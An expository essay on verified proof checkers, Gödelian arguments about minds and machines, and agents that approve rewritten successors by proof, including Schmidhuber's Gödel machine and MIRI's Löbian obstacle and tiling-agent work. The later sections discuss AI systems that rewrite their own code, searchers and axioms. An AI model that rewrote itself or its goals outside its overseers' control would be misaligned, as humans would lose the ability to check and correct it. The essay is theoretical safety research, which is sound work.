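Milawa goes through ten such replacements. The second checker accepts some common patterns of inference as single steps, including one way of regrouping "or" statements that takes eight basic steps. The eleventh accepts whole sequences of automated proof search as one step. Davis and Myreen constructed the same moderately difficult proof for several of the checkers. The proof for the second checker used about 8.3 billion memory cells and took nearly nine hours to check, while the proof for the eleventh used 27 million cells and took under three minutes. They could not construct it for the first checker, even with more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The proofs for the whole series of replacements fill 8.4 gigabytes.

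Löb's theorem does not prevent any of this. If □₁P means "the first checker accepts some proof of P" and □₂P means the same for the second checker, the fidelity claim is □₂P → □₁P. When the second checker accepts a proof of P, this claim implies only that P has a proof in the original system, not that P is true. Milawa therefore never has to prove that its original rules are sound.

Installing a checker because of such a proof is safe only if the original rules *are* sound. Suppose the axioms of a kernel like Milawa's are PA plus the false statement "PA proves a contradiction". This statement implies that every sentence has a proof, so the kernel can prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts any text as a proof of anything. Once installed, that checker accepts 0 = 1, even though the kernel's original axioms are consistent if PA is.

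### Proofs that reach the machine code

Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a separate prover based on higher-order logic, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its kernel's code follows that logic, and that a program called Jitawa runs the kernel correctly. Jitawa consists of 8,200 verified machine instructions and a small unverified program that starts them. Milawa's logic is much weaker than higher-order logic, so HOL4 can prove it sound without a new axiom.

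Together, these results prove that Milawa, when it runs on Jitawa, either stops with an error message or reports only true theorems, whatever input it receives. A program that always stopped with an error message would also satisfy this theorem, so Davis and Myreen ran Milawa through its whole series of replacements. The run took five days and produced no error. Developing and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years in total.

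The proof uncovered two minor bugs in the original kernel. Davis and Myreen do not see how anyone could have used either to derive a falsehood, but both had appeared in the text of Davis's dissertation, and many careful readers had missed them. Davis and Myreen also note that a sceptic could still doubt that HOL4 is free of bugs, that the formal definitions mean what their authors intended, and that the operating system and processor behave as the proof assumes.

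Candle extends this kind of guarantee to HOL Light. It is a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) report a HOL4 proof that every fact the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that the guarantee covers only what the kernel prints on a special output channel. A user's program can still print "0 = 1 is a theorem" as ordinary text.

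HOL4 and HOL Light use slightly different rules, but proofs in either can be translated into the other, so Candle is a checker for higher-order logic that was itself verified in higher-order logic. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2016), which laid the groundwork for Candle, explains why this is compatible with Gödel's theorem. In the paper, a statement is valid if it is true in every model, meaning every collection of objects that satisfies all the axioms. If the axioms had no model, every statement would be valid, including 0 = 1. HOL can therefore prove that its rules lead only to valid statements without proving that it is consistent.

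To conclude that Candle never proves a contradiction, we also need to know that the axioms have a model. HOL can prove this for a version of itself without the axiom of infinity, as Harrison did. For the full logic, Harrison added an axiom to HOL, while Kumar and colleagues made the existence of a suitable universe of sets an explicit hypothesis of their theorem. Readers can then see exactly which results depend on the hypothesis, and the rest of the work stays within ordinary HOL.

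### Coq and Lean

In the prover Coq, which its developers renamed Rocq in 2025, every proof is a program, and checking the proof means checking the program's type. Types can contain computations, which the checker may have to run to tell whether two types are the same. In the MetaCoq project, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for most of Coq in Coq and proved that it accepts exactly what a formal statement of Coq's rules allows. The work also revealed that Coq's official checker wrongly rejected some valid input, which the developers corrected.

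The MetaCoq proof assumes as an axiom that every well-typed computation terminates. If Coq is consistent, it cannot prove this axiom, because the axiom implies Coq's consistency. A proof of a contradiction would be a program whose return type is empty. If the program terminated, it would have to return an element of that type, which has none. Sozeau and colleagues describe their result as a move from trusting code to trusting a theory. Before their work, about one critical bug a year had turned up in Coq, usually in the code.

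Lean, a prover popular with mathematicians, has a similar project at an earlier stage. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean. The official kernel is written in C++, so stating theorems about it in Lean would first require describing C++ in Lean. The new checker is 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel but can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Carneiro reports only first steps towards proving it correct, including a formal description of Lean's type theory. Even an unverified second checker is useful, because a false proof must then pass two separately written programs.

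### From "provable" to "true"

The agent in the pump example might want to go further than any of these projects and conclude that a dose is safe once it has shown that "this dose is safe" has a proof. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, implemented this step in HOL4. They assume that a certain very large infinite set exists and use it to build a model of HOL inside HOL. They also show how to ensure that a sentence has the same meaning inside the model as outside it. If HOL proves the sentence, it is true in the model because HOL's rules are sound, so it is also true outside.

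The result is the reflection principle □P → P, which depends on the assumption about the large set, although □ refers only to proofs that do not use that assumption. This is like adding an axiom to PA that says PA's proofs are right, and Löb's theorem allows both for the same reason.

Fallenstein and Kumar had in mind self-modifying systems, which might replace all of themselves, including the part that makes replacements. The designers of such a system would still want a proof that it always keeps some safety property. The difference in strength between the two systems is awkward here, so Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented model polymorphism, which allows a proof to use the reflective step more than once. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the most important practical difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism (its use of types that can stand for many other types), and that earlier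 theoretical work had not made this obvious. The next goal was to build toy agents inside HOL.

The four verified checkers differ in where the assurance about their logic comes from:

| Checker | Prover used | Why its logic should be consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Model of HOL Light's kernel | HOL Light | An extra axiom about sets, or no axiom of infinity |
| Milawa | HOL4 | HOL is stronger than Milawa's logic |
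| Candle | HOL4 | The hypothesis that a universe of sets exists |
| MetaCoq's checker | Coq | The axiom that computations terminate |

A prover can establish that a checker's code follows the rules of its logic without relying on a stronger system or an additional assumption. The claim has the form "if this program accepts a proof of P, then the rules allow a proof of P", and Löb's theorem does not prevent such proofs. MetaCoq is a partial exception, because its checker runs computations and needs an axiom to guarantee that it will finish. Showing that the logic is consistent always requires a stronger system or an additional assumption. A formal agent could therefore rule out bugs in its checker's code, assuming the machine works correctly, but it would still need an outside reason to accept its axioms.

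### Skill at proof and access to oneself

People designed these systems and guided most of the proofs, including Milawa's proof that its checkers are faithful. Davis first planned that proof in ACL2, an older prover with a similar logic, and then used Milawa's tools to turn the plan into a proof that Milawa's kernel could check.

AI systems can now write some programs and prove them correct. In May 2025, Zhe Ye and colleagues released VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model they tested wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks but a successful proof for only 3.6%, with one attempt at each. That September, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues released a larger benchmark with 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model must write a program and prove that it meets the specification. Models succeeded in 27% of cases in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. Verus and Dafny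 find much of the proof automatically, while in Lean the model must supply more of it. On tasks that only required verifying Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year, so these figures probably understate what newer models can do.

A language model could prove software correct without proving anything about itself. If it proved Milawa's kernel correct, the theorem would be about Milawa, just as it would be if a person had proved it. The model's answers would still depend on billions of weights for which nobody has a comparable proof. People had to plan Milawa's proofs, but the resulting theorems are about Milawa's own proof-checking code.

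No person has a theorem of this kind about their own reasoning. A logician can write down the rules she intends to follow and prove, from suitable assumptions, that they are sound. She cannot prove that she follows them, because she has no written description of how she decides that a step is correct. The people who read Milawa's kernel knew the rules well but missed its two bugs, which only a formal proof about the code revealed.

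## Knowing one's own code and knowing that one is right

Some philosophers and scientists have argued that people do not need a theorem about their own reasoning, because human insight is not subject to the limits on formal systems.

### The argument that people escape

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, gave this argument its best-known form. He argued that a machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, so if it is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. But we can see that the sentence is true, because it states that it has no proof in the system, and it has none. Lucas concluded that a person can always do something that the machine cannot, and that minds are therefore not machines.

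The standard reply is that we can prove only that the system's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent. The system can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, we would have to know that the system is consistent, and we have no general method for finding that out.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture with consequences for prime numbers. As with Goldbach's conjecture, PA could refute the hypothesis by calculation if it were false. So PA with the hypothesis as an extra axiom is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, and nobody knows whether it is. If Lucas replied that an idealized mind could tell whether any given system is consistent, he would be assuming his conclusion, because no program can do that.

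Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, presents a result by the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski about anyone who follows Lucas's recipe mechanically. Suppose a computable rule takes any program that generates a consistent set of sentences and returns a sentence that the program does not generate. Because the rule is computable, some program generates the collection of all sentences the rule returns. If this collection were consistent, applying the rule to that program would return a sentence outside the collection, which is impossible because the collection contains everything the rule returns. So the collection is inconsistent, and a person who asserted all of it would contradict herself. The rule also returns sentences for some inconsistent programs, and she has no general way to tell which ones.

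Lucas's recipe can go wrong even with a consistent system. If PA is consistent, so is PA with the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction". The statement that this enlarged system is consistent is then true, but adding it as an axiom produces a contradiction, because the system already proves that it is inconsistent. The term *Gödel sentence* is also looser than it seems. As *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) points out, a consistent system can prove that a false sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. The enlarged system does this with 0 = 1. It proves that 0 = 1 is false and that "0 = 1 has no proof" is false, so it proves them equivalent.

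### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His first conclusion, stated more carefully than Lucas's, is that mathematicians do not establish mathematical truths with an algorithm they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this conclusion in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). That conclusion leaves open the possibility that human reasoning is a sound formal system F whose soundness we cannot establish.

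Penrose thought it very unlikely that we could have F in front of us and not see that its axioms are true and its rules valid, since nobody reasons by rules they find fundamentally dubious. Chalmers replied that F might be a simulation of an entire brain. A theorem of the logician William Craig converts any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the brain process itself, so nobody could tell by inspection that they are valid.

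Chalmers finds Penrose's other argument, from the end of the third chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*, much more challenging. In it, a mathematician supposes that she "is F", meaning that F captures everything she can prove.

1. She knows that her reasoning is sound. So if she is F, then F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F together with the assumption "I am F". If the assumption is true, F′ is also sound.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
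4. But she has just derived that sentence using only her own reasoning and the assumption that she is F. F′ contains both, so F′ can prove it.
5. This is a contradiction, so she is not F.

She never has to inspect F, and the same reasoning applies to any other system. Penrose concludes that no formal system captures human mathematical reasoning.

Chalmers blames the contradiction on line 1, the belief that she knows she is sound. Using a derivation Daryl McCullough suggested, he shows that certainty of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even without F. He assumes that whenever the mathematician can assert something with certainty, she can also assert that she believes it. He also assumes that she knows this about herself and knows she can draw simple inferences. These are the derivability conditions with "I believe" in place of "PA proves". She can then construct the sentence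 "I do not believe this sentence" and repeat the proof of Gödel's second theorem. If she is certain that she believes no contradiction, she proves the sentence, comes to believe it, and so reaches a contradiction.

This derivation does not require her beliefs to come from a program. A mind that no computer could imitate would face the same contradiction, so the contradiction gives no reason to think that human minds are of that kind.

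Penrose (1996), answering Chalmers and eight other commentators, replied that a reasoner can trust itself if its assertions are limited to a suitable class of sentences. He uses P-sentences, which each state that a particular computation never halts. A hypothetical mind asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else, but it may reflect privately that all its assertions are true. For this mind, "I do not believe this sentence" is not a P-sentence, because no program generates its beliefs. The mind therefore never has to assert or deny it, and no contradiction arises.

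Penrose is right that self-trust can be harmless under such a restriction. But if a program generates the beliefs, "this program never outputs this sentence" is a P-sentence, and the restriction no longer helps. A program that trusted all its outputs and knew its own text would reach the contradiction. To show that people are not programs, Penrose still needs supposing "I am F" to have the same effect as knowing which program one is.

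Whether Penrose's argument succeeds depends on the theory of truth it uses. Cheng explains that the argument needs a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth, and that there are several rival theories of this notion. Koellner formalized the argument using Solomon Feferman's theory, with axioms for what an ideal mind can know. The argument fails in that system, which also can neither prove nor refute the claim that some program generates all the arithmetic such a mind can know. The argument might fare better under a different theory of truth, but nobody has settled which theory is right.

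### What Gödel concluded

Gödel himself was more cautious. In a lecture in 1951 he considered everything that an idealized human mind could prove, with no limits on time or memory, and argued that at least one of two things must hold:

- No program generates exactly the mathematics that this mind can prove.
- There are mathematical truths that this mind can never prove.

Suppose a program generates exactly what the mind can prove, and that all of it is true. By the incompleteness theorem, the program fails to generate some truth of arithmetic. The mind therefore cannot prove that truth, nor can it prove the negation, which is false.

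Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the mind surpasses every machine and can reach every mathematical truth, but he admitted that he could prove neither claim. Koellner quotes a later conversation in which Gödel allowed that a theorem-proving computer might be equivalent to human mathematical intuition. In that case, Gödel said, either we do not know the computer's exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly.

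In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), an influential criticism of Lucas, Paul Benacerraf similarly concluded that a person may be a machine but, if so, cannot know which one.

### Why the two kinds of knowledge clash

Logicians have since made this exact. They add an operator K to the language of PA and read Kφ as "the agent knows φ", where φ may itself mention what the agent knows. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, states the usual axioms:

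- The agent knows every logically valid sentence.
- Closure: K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).
- Factivity: Kφ → φ.
- Self-reflection: Kφ → KKφ.

The agent also knows the axioms of PA and, in the standard version, these axioms about knowledge. This is an extreme idealization, since most valid sentences are too long for anyone to read. Koellner grants it because the more an ideal mind can know, the easier it should be to show that such a mind surpasses every machine.

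Factivity means that whatever the agent knows is true. *Known* factivity, K(Kφ → φ), means that the agent also knows this about itself. An agent could be right about everything it knows without knowing this.

Suppose that program *e* prints exactly the sentences the agent knows, and that the agent knows this. Then K(Kφ ↔ *e* prints φ) holds for every sentence φ. Since PA can describe programs, "*e* prints φ" is an arithmetical statement.

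1. K(Kφ → φ). This is known factivity.
2. K(*e* prints φ → Kφ). This is half of what the agent knows about its code.
3. K(*e* prints φ → φ). This follows from lines 1 and 2 by closure.

Line 3 is the reflection principle for the agent's own system. The agent knows exactly the sentences that *e* prints, so "*e* prints φ" serves as □φ. By Löb's theorem, an agent that knows this principle for every sentence also knows every sentence, including 0 = 1.

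A single sentence is enough to see the contradiction. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "*e* does not print G". Put G for φ in line 3:

4. K(*e* prints G → *e* does not print G). This combines line 3 with the equivalence.
5. K(*e* does not print G), because a statement that implies its own negation is false.
6. KG, by the equivalence again.
7. *e* prints G, because *e* prints everything the agent knows.
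8. *e* does not print G, by line 5 and factivity.

The derivation needs both kinds of knowledge. Without known factivity there is no line 1, and without known code there is no line 2.

William Reinhardt published a theorem of this kind in 1985. He distinguished three claims that a mechanist might make about an ideal knower. They are easy to confuse because two of them differ only in the order of their first two symbols. In the table, "K = *e*" means "*e* prints exactly what the agent knows".

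| Claim | In symbols | Consistent with known factivity? |
|---|---|---|
| Some program prints exactly what I know | ∃*e* (K = *e*) | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| I know that some program does | K ∃*e* (K = *e*) | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a program that I know to be the one | ∃*e* K (K = *e*) | No (Reinhardt) |

Koellner suggests that people who thought they had proved that minds are not machines may have glimpsed a proof that the last claim is false. But that proof does not refute the other two claims. He argues that the axioms behind the table, together with standard axioms for truth, seem to cover everything Lucas and the early Penrose assumed. These axioms prove Gödel's disjunction, but they do not prove that the mind is not a machine.

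### Knowing that one is some machine

Reinhardt conjectured that an agent can consistently know both that it is always right and that it is some machine. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000 by constructing an agent for which all the assumptions are true together. The construction is difficult and relies on deep theorems about the structure of ordinal numbers, which extend counting into the infinite.

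The derivation above does not apply to Carlson's knower, because the knower does not know its own program's number. It can reason that some program prints everything it knows, that this program prints only truths, and therefore that the program's Gödel sentence is true. But that sentence contains the program's number, so the knower cannot write it down and has not proved any particular Gödel sentence.

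Testing candidate programs would not help in general. As Cheng notes, Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every candidate, whether that candidate prints exactly what the agent knows.

### A machine that knows its code

Alexander's machine, by contrast, knows its exact code but does not know that it is always right. His construction uses the recursion theorem. For each number *n*, he defines a set of axioms Σ(*n*) that contains the axioms of PA, the axioms about knowledge except factivity, and, for each sentence φ, the axiom "I know φ exactly when program *n* prints φ".

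Finally, it says of each of these axioms that the agent knows it.

Given *n*, a computer can work out a program that prints everything that follows from Σ(*n*). For most values of *n*, this program prints different sentences from program *n*, so the axiom about program *n* is false. But the recursion theorem guarantees that for some *n* the two print the same sentences. Alexander takes that *n* and defines a machine that knows exactly what follows from Σ(*n*), which makes the axiom about program *n* true. He then checks that the other axioms are true, so everything that follows from Σ(*n*) is true.

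The machine is therefore right about everything it knows, and it knows exactly which program it is, but it does not know that it is always right. By Löb's theorem, it knows "if I know φ, then φ" only when it already knows φ. Alexander can prove that the machine is always right because he reasons from outside it, using a definition of truth for the machine's whole language that the language itself cannot express.

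Alexander also describes groups of machines that know about each other. In one such group, each machine knows the exact code of every machine, including itself, and knows that the machines below it in a certain ordering are always right. In another, each machine knows that it and the machines below it are always right, but knows the exact code only of those below. A machine can thus know both another machine's code and that the other machine is always right, even though it cannot know both about itself.

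### Whether the ignorance is an advantage

Chalmers defends the idea that people are machines by arguing that we cannot discover by introspection which formal system we are. We might find out from brain scans, but these would be evidence from outside the system, so learning from them that the system is sound would not create a contradiction. A formal agent cannot use this defence if it stores its own text and has an axiom identifying that text as its own. It has to give up known factivity, while a person who does not know her own code can keep it without contradiction.

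This is a real difference between the two, but it is not a special human ability, because Carlson's knower can itself be a machine. A designer can choose which kind of agent to build by including either an axiom that identifies the agent's code or an axiom that its knowledge is always true. Storing the code does not cause the contradiction unless the agent also knows that the code is its own.

The certainty that the person keeps, that whatever she knows is true, is also less useful than it seems. It follows from the ordinary meaning of "know" and does not help her identify which of her beliefs are knowledge. If she learned that program *e* generates all her mathematical convictions, the same certainty would become "whatever *e* prints is true". That is a substantial claim about infinitely many sentences. She could know it only if *e* left out something she knows, so she can keep her certainty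 only as long as she does not know which program she is.

Carlson's theorem shows that her certainty is consistent, which is much weaker than showing that it is justified. Gödel made a related point in his 1951 lecture, saying that if the mind were a machine unable to understand its own workings fully, it would mistake this inability for inexhaustibility.

The formal agent loses less than one might expect, because its theorem about the pump never depended on a claim about its own reliability.

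### Reasoners that make mistakes

All these theorems describe agents that are never wrong, but people often are. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, argues that Gödel's argument therefore does not apply to actual human thought. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction implies every sentence. If people reasoned only by formal rules, one pair of conflicting beliefs would commit them to every arithmetical statement, true or false. But people who contradict themselves do not go on to conclude that 0 = 1. Charlesworth reports that in some experiments on estimating magnitudes, a third of the participants gave answers that were off by roughly 30,000%, though they could presumably still do everyday arithmetic.

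Alan Turing had already suggested that machines might avoid the theorems' limits by being fallible. Charlesworth quotes him as saying in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible ..." Turing added that the theorems do not determine how much intelligence a machine may show if it does not claim to be infallible.

Penrose objects that individual mathematicians can recognize and correct their mistakes by comparison with an ideal standard of proof, and that his argument concerns that standard. Chalmers also avoids relying on human error to answer Penrose. If our mistakes were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, no sound formal system could match our whole competence in arithmetic, which Chalmers finds implausible.

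Charlesworth's theorem does not require the agent to be infallible. He treats an agent as any function from questions to answers, where only the first answer counts, as with a move in chess. The agent may be inconsistent or, like a rock, give no answers at all. Charlesworth proves that either no program can simulate the agent's answers, or there is a particular program M such that the agent cannot correctly say whether M halts.

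The reason is essentially Turing's. If a program can simulate the agent, M can simulate the agent's answer about M and do the opposite. The agent has to choose between "M halts" and "M runs forever", because if it only had to say whether a given statement was true, it could get every true statement right by always answering "true".

This limit applies equally to a formal agent and to a person whom a program can simulate, whether or not they are consistent. But it is modest, because it concerns only one awkward question for each agent, which another agent may find easy. It also depends on counting only the first answer. If the agent says that M runs forever, M will halt once it has simulated that answer, and the agent can watch M halt and then change its answer.

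A simple program can do the same for every computation. It first answers "runs forever", then runs the computation and switches to "halts" if the computation stops. It changes each answer at most once, and its final answer is always right. The P-sentences it never withdraws are exactly the true ones, which are also the ones Penrose's ideal mind asserts. No program can list them all without ever listing a false one, but this program eventually gets each one right by correcting its mistakes. So, at least for these sentences, correcting errors and approaching an ideal standard requires nothing beyond computation.

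The drawback is that the program never determines which of its remaining "runs forever" answers are final. Allowing revision does not remove incompleteness either. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends Gödel's results to reasoners that may withdraw statements, counting only the statements they eventually settle on. Such a reasoner should not claim that all its current assertions are true, because some may be mistakes it has yet to correct. Most people would say the same of their own beliefs without having read their own code.

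## Proving that a rewritten self can be trusted

An agent that knows its own code can also change it. Before handing control to the rewritten agent, its successor, it may require a proof that the successor will do at least as well. Milawa requires a similar proof before it replaces its checker, but a person proposes the change and only the checker changes. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would search for improvements to every part of itself and install one as soon as it had proved the change worthwhile. Ten years later, two researchers at MIRI argued that Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that approve their successors by proof.

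### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can use any existing method, including AIXItl. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine, including itself.

1. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial program, its goal and whatever its designers know about the environment. A hardware axiom might state that the instruction counter goes up by one at each step unless there is a jump. A reward axiom might state that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The goal is a utility function, such as the expected sum of all future rewards.
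2. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can read the machine's memory, and they can also write a candidate replacement program called *switchprog*. Every line they add to a proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a rule.
3. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a "target theorem", which states that running *switchprog* at a certain time t₁ has higher utility than leaving the program as it is and searching on.
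4. A checking routine makes sure that t₁ is still in the future, waits until then, and hands control to *switchprog*. This program may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. It may even replace the searcher and the axioms.

The machine can also read part of its memory and add what it finds as a theorem, such as "at time 7,775,555, bits 6 to 9 were 1001". Schmidhuber includes this because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. This method does not work for a counter that changes while the machine is reading it, although the machine may be able to deduce the counter's value from its code.

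The target theorem compares switching now with continuing to search. Continuing to search includes every better replacement the machine would find later, so a proof must show that switching now is more useful than waiting for those. This prevents the machine from accepting the first small gain it finds. The machine also judges each change by its present utility function, so it will not replace that function with one that gives imaginary rewards unless the replacement is useful by its present standards.

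The searcher gives more time to simpler proof-writing programs, which have higher starting probabilities. A program with a starting probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. The total time is at most a constant multiple of what the best proof-writing program needs, but the constant grows with the inverse of that program's probability. With ten possible instructions, a program of 30 instructions has a probability of 10^−30. A Gödel machine could shorten the search by rewriting its searcher, which AIXItl can never do, but it first has to find a proof using the original, slow searcher. Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* leaves open which useful theorems designers should add as axioms to give the machine a head start.

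### What its optimality theorem needs

Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every switch is "globally optimal", meaning that it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. He argues that if the switch were not the better choice, the machine could not have proved that it was.

The theorem needs the machine's axioms to be sound, at least about utility, and not just consistent. The machine cannot check their soundness for itself. For example, adding the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction" to PA leaves it consistent, but the axiom could mislead a Gödel machine just as it could mislead AIXItl. If the machine's life had no fixed end, it could prove that it should switch to a program that searches for the contradiction in return for an enormous reward.

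Schmidhuber acknowledges that, because of Gödel's theorem, the machine must ignore some useful rewrites whose usefulness it cannot prove. This doesn't trouble him, since where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either." That is true of a person who accepts only proofs from the same axioms, but engineers install unproved software every day because it has passed its tests.

His partial answer is that the axioms include probability theory, so the machine needs to prove only that a rewrite raises *expected* utility. A robot that is unsure where to find petrol can still prove that one search plan is better on average. The machine can also learn from tests if the test inputs come from the same distribution as future inputs, because statistics then gives a provable bound on how often a new routine is likely to fail.

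Uncertainty about mathematics is harder to handle. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even if nobody has found the proof. It therefore can't treat a conjecture as probably true because it has survived a billion checks, though a programmer might reasonably rely on that conjecture to speed up a program. People can also adopt a new axiom because it seems true, and a designer can then give it to the machine. People can therefore accept an unprovable rewrite, but they take a risk that the Gödel machine's rule excludes.

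### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simpler agent in a 2013 draft for MIRI, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent acts only after proving that the action achieves its goal. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" if it produces further agents like itself, and in this setting it can trust them if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

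Imagine a more ambitious pump agent, called Parent. It reasons from PA and gives a dose *d* only after proving S(*d*), the statement that *d* is safe. Parent could hand over to Child, which follows the same rule and uses the same axioms but searches for proofs much faster. Parent's rule applies to this action too, so it needs a proof that Child will give only safe doses. The natural proof has three lines:

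1. If Child gives *d*, then □S(*d*). Parent can prove this by reading Child's code.
2. If □S(*d*), then S(*d*).
3. So if Child gives *d*, then S(*d*).

Line 2 is the reflection principle, and Parent needs it for every dose that Child might give. Suppose PA proved it for all doses at once. A proof that every dose is safe gives a proof for each dose, so PA would also prove that if "every dose is safe" is provable, then every dose is safe. This is the reflection principle for that sentence, so by Löb's theorem PA would prove that every dose is safe, including lethal ones.

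Parent might instead try to prove that Child will never give a certain dose. If only Child's rule prevents that dose, Parent has to prove that S(*d*) has no proof, which PA cannot do either. Parent is left with doses that it can prove safe without relying on Child's reasoning, so it has to do in advance the work it wanted Child to do.

Because of this obstacle, an agent that requires line 2 has to reject even an exact copy of itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, stress that such an agent can fail to justify "even obviously safe rewrites". This is different from the familiar point that some safe programs have no proof of safety, which a designer could live with by rejecting those programs. The obstacle does not arise if Child's code limits the total dose to ten units, as the original pump program does. Parent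 can then use the code alone to prove that Child is safe, whatever Child believes.

Such a fixed limit is harder to write for an agent that has to act in situations its designers did not foresee. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, considers agents whose later versions may be far more intelligent than the version that has to approve them. The earlier version cannot list what a more intelligent one will do, so it has to rely on general facts about how the later version reasons. The most obvious fact of this kind is line 2, which the earlier version cannot use.

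The Gödel machine seems to face the same difficulty. Schmidhuber suggests that it may easily prove the benefit of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. The faster searcher would find later rewrites sooner, but this is a benefit only if those rewrites are improvements. The machine can prove only that each rewrite would come with a proof that it is an improvement, and it needs reflection to conclude that the rewrite is in fact an improvement. Schmidhuber's paper does not discuss this step. If the machine has a known, finite lifetime, it can prove reflection for all proofs short enough to fit into that lifetime. But Pudlák's bounds indicate that such a proof of reflection can be nearly as long as the longest proofs it covers, so writing it could use up much of the machine's lifetime.

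### Three generations of weaker axioms

An agent can trust a successor that reasons from a weaker system. Let PA₁ be PA with the extra axioms "if PA proves P, then P", one for each sentence P. Let PA₂ be PA₁ with the corresponding axioms about proofs from PA₁. A designer could then build this family:

| Agent | Reasons from | Whose proofs it can trust in general |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | PA₂ | PA₁ and PA |
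| Parent | PA₁ | PA |
| Child | PA | Finite parts of PA |

Grandparent knows that Parent acts only on proofs from PA₁, and its extra axioms state that whatever PA₁ proves is true, so it can approve Parent without knowing what Parent will do. This approval covers Parent's decision to build Child, because Parent will build Child only after proving from PA₁ that doing so is safe. Parent can prove this because it trusts proofs from PA.

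Child cannot approve a copy of itself. It could build a successor that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, but that successor would be weaker still. Yudkowsky compared the strength of the axioms to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that gets shorter when a cell divides. A designer who wants a hundred generations can start with PA₁₀₀. Logicians can extend the series beyond the finite numbers, but every descending chain in it still ends after finitely many steps. The method also gives the weakest axioms to the latest agents, which designers would probably expect to be the most capable.

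### Trust for a limited number of steps

Giving an agent full trust in its own proofs not only makes a system like PA inconsistent but can also lead the agent to put off its goal forever. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and each day it can either press it or leave it to its successor. The successor will act only on a proof that its action leads to the button being pressed. If today's agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed and leaves it for tomorrow. Every successor reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

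MIRI researchers found a repair, which they called parametric polymorphism, that lets an agent approve successors with the same axioms indefinitely. In a simplified version, the designer adds a symbol κ to the language of PA. It stands for some natural number, but the axioms do not fix which one. Let T be PA with this symbol and, for each formula φ, the axiom

> If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

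So a proof about κ guarantees the same statement only for κ − 1. All of T's theorems are true for every value of κ, by induction. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If all the theorems are true when κ is *n*, the new axioms are true when κ is *n* + 1, and so are the theorems that follow from them.

Suppose Parent and Child both reason from T, and each acts only after proving "there will be no overdose in the next κ steps". Parent wants to give a safe dose and then hand over to Child. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, Child will act only on a proof that the κ steps after the handover are safe, and Parent can conclude from the axiom that the first κ − 1 of these are safe. Counting its own safe step, Parent has proved κ steps safe, so it can approve Child. Child can approve the next agent by the same argument. Because the theorems hold for every κ, the family never gives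 an overdose.

T proves that it is consistent if κ is greater than 0, but it avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem because it never proves that κ is greater than 0. The designer, who knows that κ can be any number, can conclude that the whole line of agents is safe, but the agents cannot. The method suits goals that require avoiding something at every step. An agent that had to press a button within κ steps would have to allow for κ = 0, where it cannot rely on a successor. This prevents the agent from procrastinating, but also from leaving the job to a competent successor. T also gives an agent no reason to approve a successor with stronger axioms than its own.

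### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent could also give up certainty. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed in 2013 that a system can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities without contradiction, if it knows those probabilities only approximately. Their principle states that if the probability of a sentence A lies strictly between two rational numbers *a* and *b*, the system is certain that it does.

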